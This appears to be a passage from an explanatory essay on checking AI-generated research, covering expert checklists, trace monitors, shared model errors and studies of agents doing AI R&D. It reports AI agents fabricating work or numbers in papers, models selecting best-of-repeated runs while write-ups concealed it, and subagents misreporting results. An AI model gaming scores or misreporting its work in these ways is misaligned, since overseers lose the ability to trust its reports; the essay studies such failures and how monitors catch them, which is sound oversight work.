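The research questions GPT-4 wrote for Recchia and colleagues give an idea of how well a model can draw up such a list. Experts examined its suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly. Each list contained at least one suggestion that would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but on average only 39% of the suggestions would. The figure was 55% among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, and participants had no way to tell which ones to follow.

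An expert can write the list instead. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and to state what a successful one would have to include. An AI system turned these conditions into checklists, to which the scientists made 112 edits. Some items concern the science, and others concern integrity, such as whether every number in the paper matches an entry in the experiment's logs. Nobody knew the results of these studies in advance, so there was no reference answer to compare with.

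Nine AI agents then each attempted all 15 studies. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match the logs. One failed item was enough to fail the check, so the 114 papers were not equally bad. GPT-6 Astra had the best integrity record, passing on 11 of its 15 papers. That record may be inflated, because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge that applied the checklists and could have been lenient towards its own work.

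The method saves expert time, because one checklist served nine papers and the scientists didn't have to read any of them. However, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a paper that meets them all could still be wrong in a way that the scientist didn't foresee.

### Working that weaker readers can use

Developers could also train a model to write for a less able reader. In a prover–verifier game, a weak verifier learns to reject wrong answers from a stronger model that tries to mislead it. Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2024 that such games make models' outputs easier to follow.

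In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful existing traces are to weaker models. They took traces that ended in a correct answer, cut them off at many points, and gave each beginning to a small model to finish. A trace's "transfer utility" is the small model's average accuracy across the cuts. If the small model fails with the first 20% and 40% of a trace but succeeds with 60%, 80% and 100%, the trace scores 3/5 = 0.6.

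Across 84,396 traces from 12 open models, more accurate models tended to write less useful traces (a rank correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. However, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 did well on both measures, sharing third place for accuracy and ranking first and third for transfer utility.

The researchers then asked weak monitors whether traces were right or wrong. Some faulty traces had an error that a larger model had planted, and others were natural failures on problems that most of the 12 models got wrong. The table shows how well the monitors did on mathematics problems. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged traces that are wrong.

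| Model that wrote the trace | F1, planted errors | F1, natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.901 | 0.846 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.832 | 0.470 |

On mathematics, monitors raised fewer false alarms about models whose traces had higher transfer utility (for one monitor, the rank correlations were 0.90 with planted errors and 0.87 with natural ones), and they caught more of those models' errors. On logic puzzles with planted errors, that monitor again raised fewer false alarms about such models but didn't catch more of their errors.

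On graduate-level science, the advantage disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for trace length. They explain that checking these traces requires knowledge of scientific facts that their monitors, which had at most 7 billion parameters, lacked.

These are correlations, so training a model to write more useful traces might not make it easier to monitor. Current training may not encourage more useful traces either. Transfer utility had almost no relationship with the scores of three reward models when the comparison included only problems that all 12 models had solved.

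### Mistakes that models share

All of these methods work better if the models involved make different mistakes. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of errors. If they miss them independently, all three miss only 0.2³ = 0.8%. But if half of each monitor's misses are errors that no model of its generation can detect, the three together miss just over 10%, and adding more monitors won't bring the figure below 10%.

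Several results suggest that shared mistakes are common, although none measures the overlap directly. Roytburg and colleagues could collect their natural failures only because there were many problems that most of the 12 models, from seven developers, failed to solve. The models may not have given the same wrong answers, but their shared failures mean that a second model is least reliable where the first most needs checking. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, no way of pooling model judges significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges, whereas pooling people did. We would expect this if the models tended to be wrong about the same claims.

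An overseer can choose a check that is less likely to repeat the model's errors, such as a test run, a measurement or a table of isotopes. These don't depend on the training data that misled the model.

### AI research as a worked case

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research. According to AISI, models write and run code, carry out experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Two experiments from 2026 show what those people would have to check.

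*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a human method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the task's terms. Fable 5's method didn't help.

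Both write-ups implied success. The models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good by chance. If a score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

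A trace monitor could have caught this. Both models noted in their traces that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). A reader doesn't need to know machine learning to see that something is wrong. The traces also showed that the models had built on existing methods they barely acknowledged in their write-ups.

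Epoch couldn't tell from the traces how much of each improvement was real. To find out, it had to remove the effect of the repeats, compare methods at similar training times and know what the human method had achieved. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the models' research carefully, which undercuts the value of delegating it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did essentially all of the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

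The papers were not good enough, but a monitor looking for dishonesty would have found little to report. The researchers found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. Subagents, extra copies of a model that do part of the work, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

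Some of the faults were visible in the logs. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A monitor that compared the plan with the logs could have flagged these problems in time to act on them.

Finding the central faults required judgement about the research. In one project, the agent had to design a way to detect when a certain kind of model was receiving unfamiliar data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and argued that no useful signal existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Nguyen also recognised that the work largely repeated earlier papers, which a reader would need to know those papers to notice.

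AI reviewers found many of the same faults. One noted that the failure of six hand-designed measures doesn't establish that nothing would work, which is essentially Nguyen's objection. But the reviews listed the fatal problems beside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, adding caveats when they needed to start again. The agents' own reviewer usually returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues add that because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

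The researchers repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all of the same failures, which is further evidence that models from different developers can share weaknesses.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. It also shows how much time this kind of oversight takes. According to the researchers' own summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs.

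A review also depends on what the reviewer can see. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free tool, recommended accepting early drafts that the other AI reviewers criticised. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise warns against trusting that tool alone, and identified three kinds of failure by having reviewers check the files behind a paper as well as its text.

### Could stronger monitors be enough?

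People who expect monitors to solve the problem can point to very fast progress. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark of errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July a model found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

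Expert review is also unreliable in some fields, so a monitor doesn't have to be perfect to improve on it. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A strong model may also know more facts than any one specialist, so it could catch both the wrong half-life and the misuse of a plain average in the same reading.

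This argument is probably right for many routine errors. But the 99% figure is for recall on papers that each had a single error of a kind already classified in the benchmark, and the false-alarm rate comes from tests of a different, earlier model. Such a test also needs errors that somebody has already identified, so it can't measure how often a monitor misses errors that nobody has noticed.

Some judgements also remain unstable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts on the same kind of question. Even a stronger monitor can't use data it hasn't been given.

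If a monitor has more expertise than the people in charge, they no longer need to judge each answer, but they need to know how often it passes work that contains errors. Experts can estimate this by checking a random sample of the work it passed. If they check 100 items thoroughly and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%, because at a rate of 3% the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). The sample has to include work that the monitor passed with high confidence, because that is where errors would be if the monitor and the model it checks made the same mistake.

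### Who should check what

These results suggest giving each check the questions it can answer.

| Question | Who or what should answer it | What the check needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the model plan to mislead, hide failed runs or ignore instructions? | Trace monitor | The raw trace and a record of the model's actions |
| Which claims did the model mark as uncertain or take from memory? | Trace monitor | The raw trace |
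| Do the numbers in the report match the logs? | A program or a second model | The code, the logs and the report |
| Does the result hold up? | A new run, a test or a formal proof checker | The means to repeat the work, and a correct statement of what it should show |
| Is a stated fact right? | A lookup | A reliable source outside the model |
| Does the evidence support the conclusion, and is the work new? | An expert | Knowledge of the field and enough time |

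The trace monitor can help the other checks even when it can't judge correctness. It can flag a half-life the model recalled from memory, or an assumption the argument depends on, so that someone can check it first. A debate or a critic can do the same by finding the point on which two models disagree. Where possible, whoever does the independent check should start without seeing the model's conclusion, because judges who have seen an answer tend to find support for it.

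An overseer should call an expert when no test or source can settle a point that the conclusion depends on, or when independent checks disagree and nobody present can explain why. The decision also depends on how much a mistake would cost. If an expert review costs $2,000 and acting on a wrong result would cost $50,000, a review that reliably catches mistakes is worth paying for whenever the chance of a mistake is above 4%. Signs of doubt in the trace can help estimate that chance, but they will be missing when the model is confidently wrong. An expert should therefore review the result when a mistake would be expensive, even if no monitor has flagged a problem.

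Experts can do some of the checking in advance. Before any agent began, the scientists in *Into the Unknown* wrote down what a good study would need. A program or a less expert reader can apply much of such a list, and experts can then spend their remaining time on faults that nobody thought to include.
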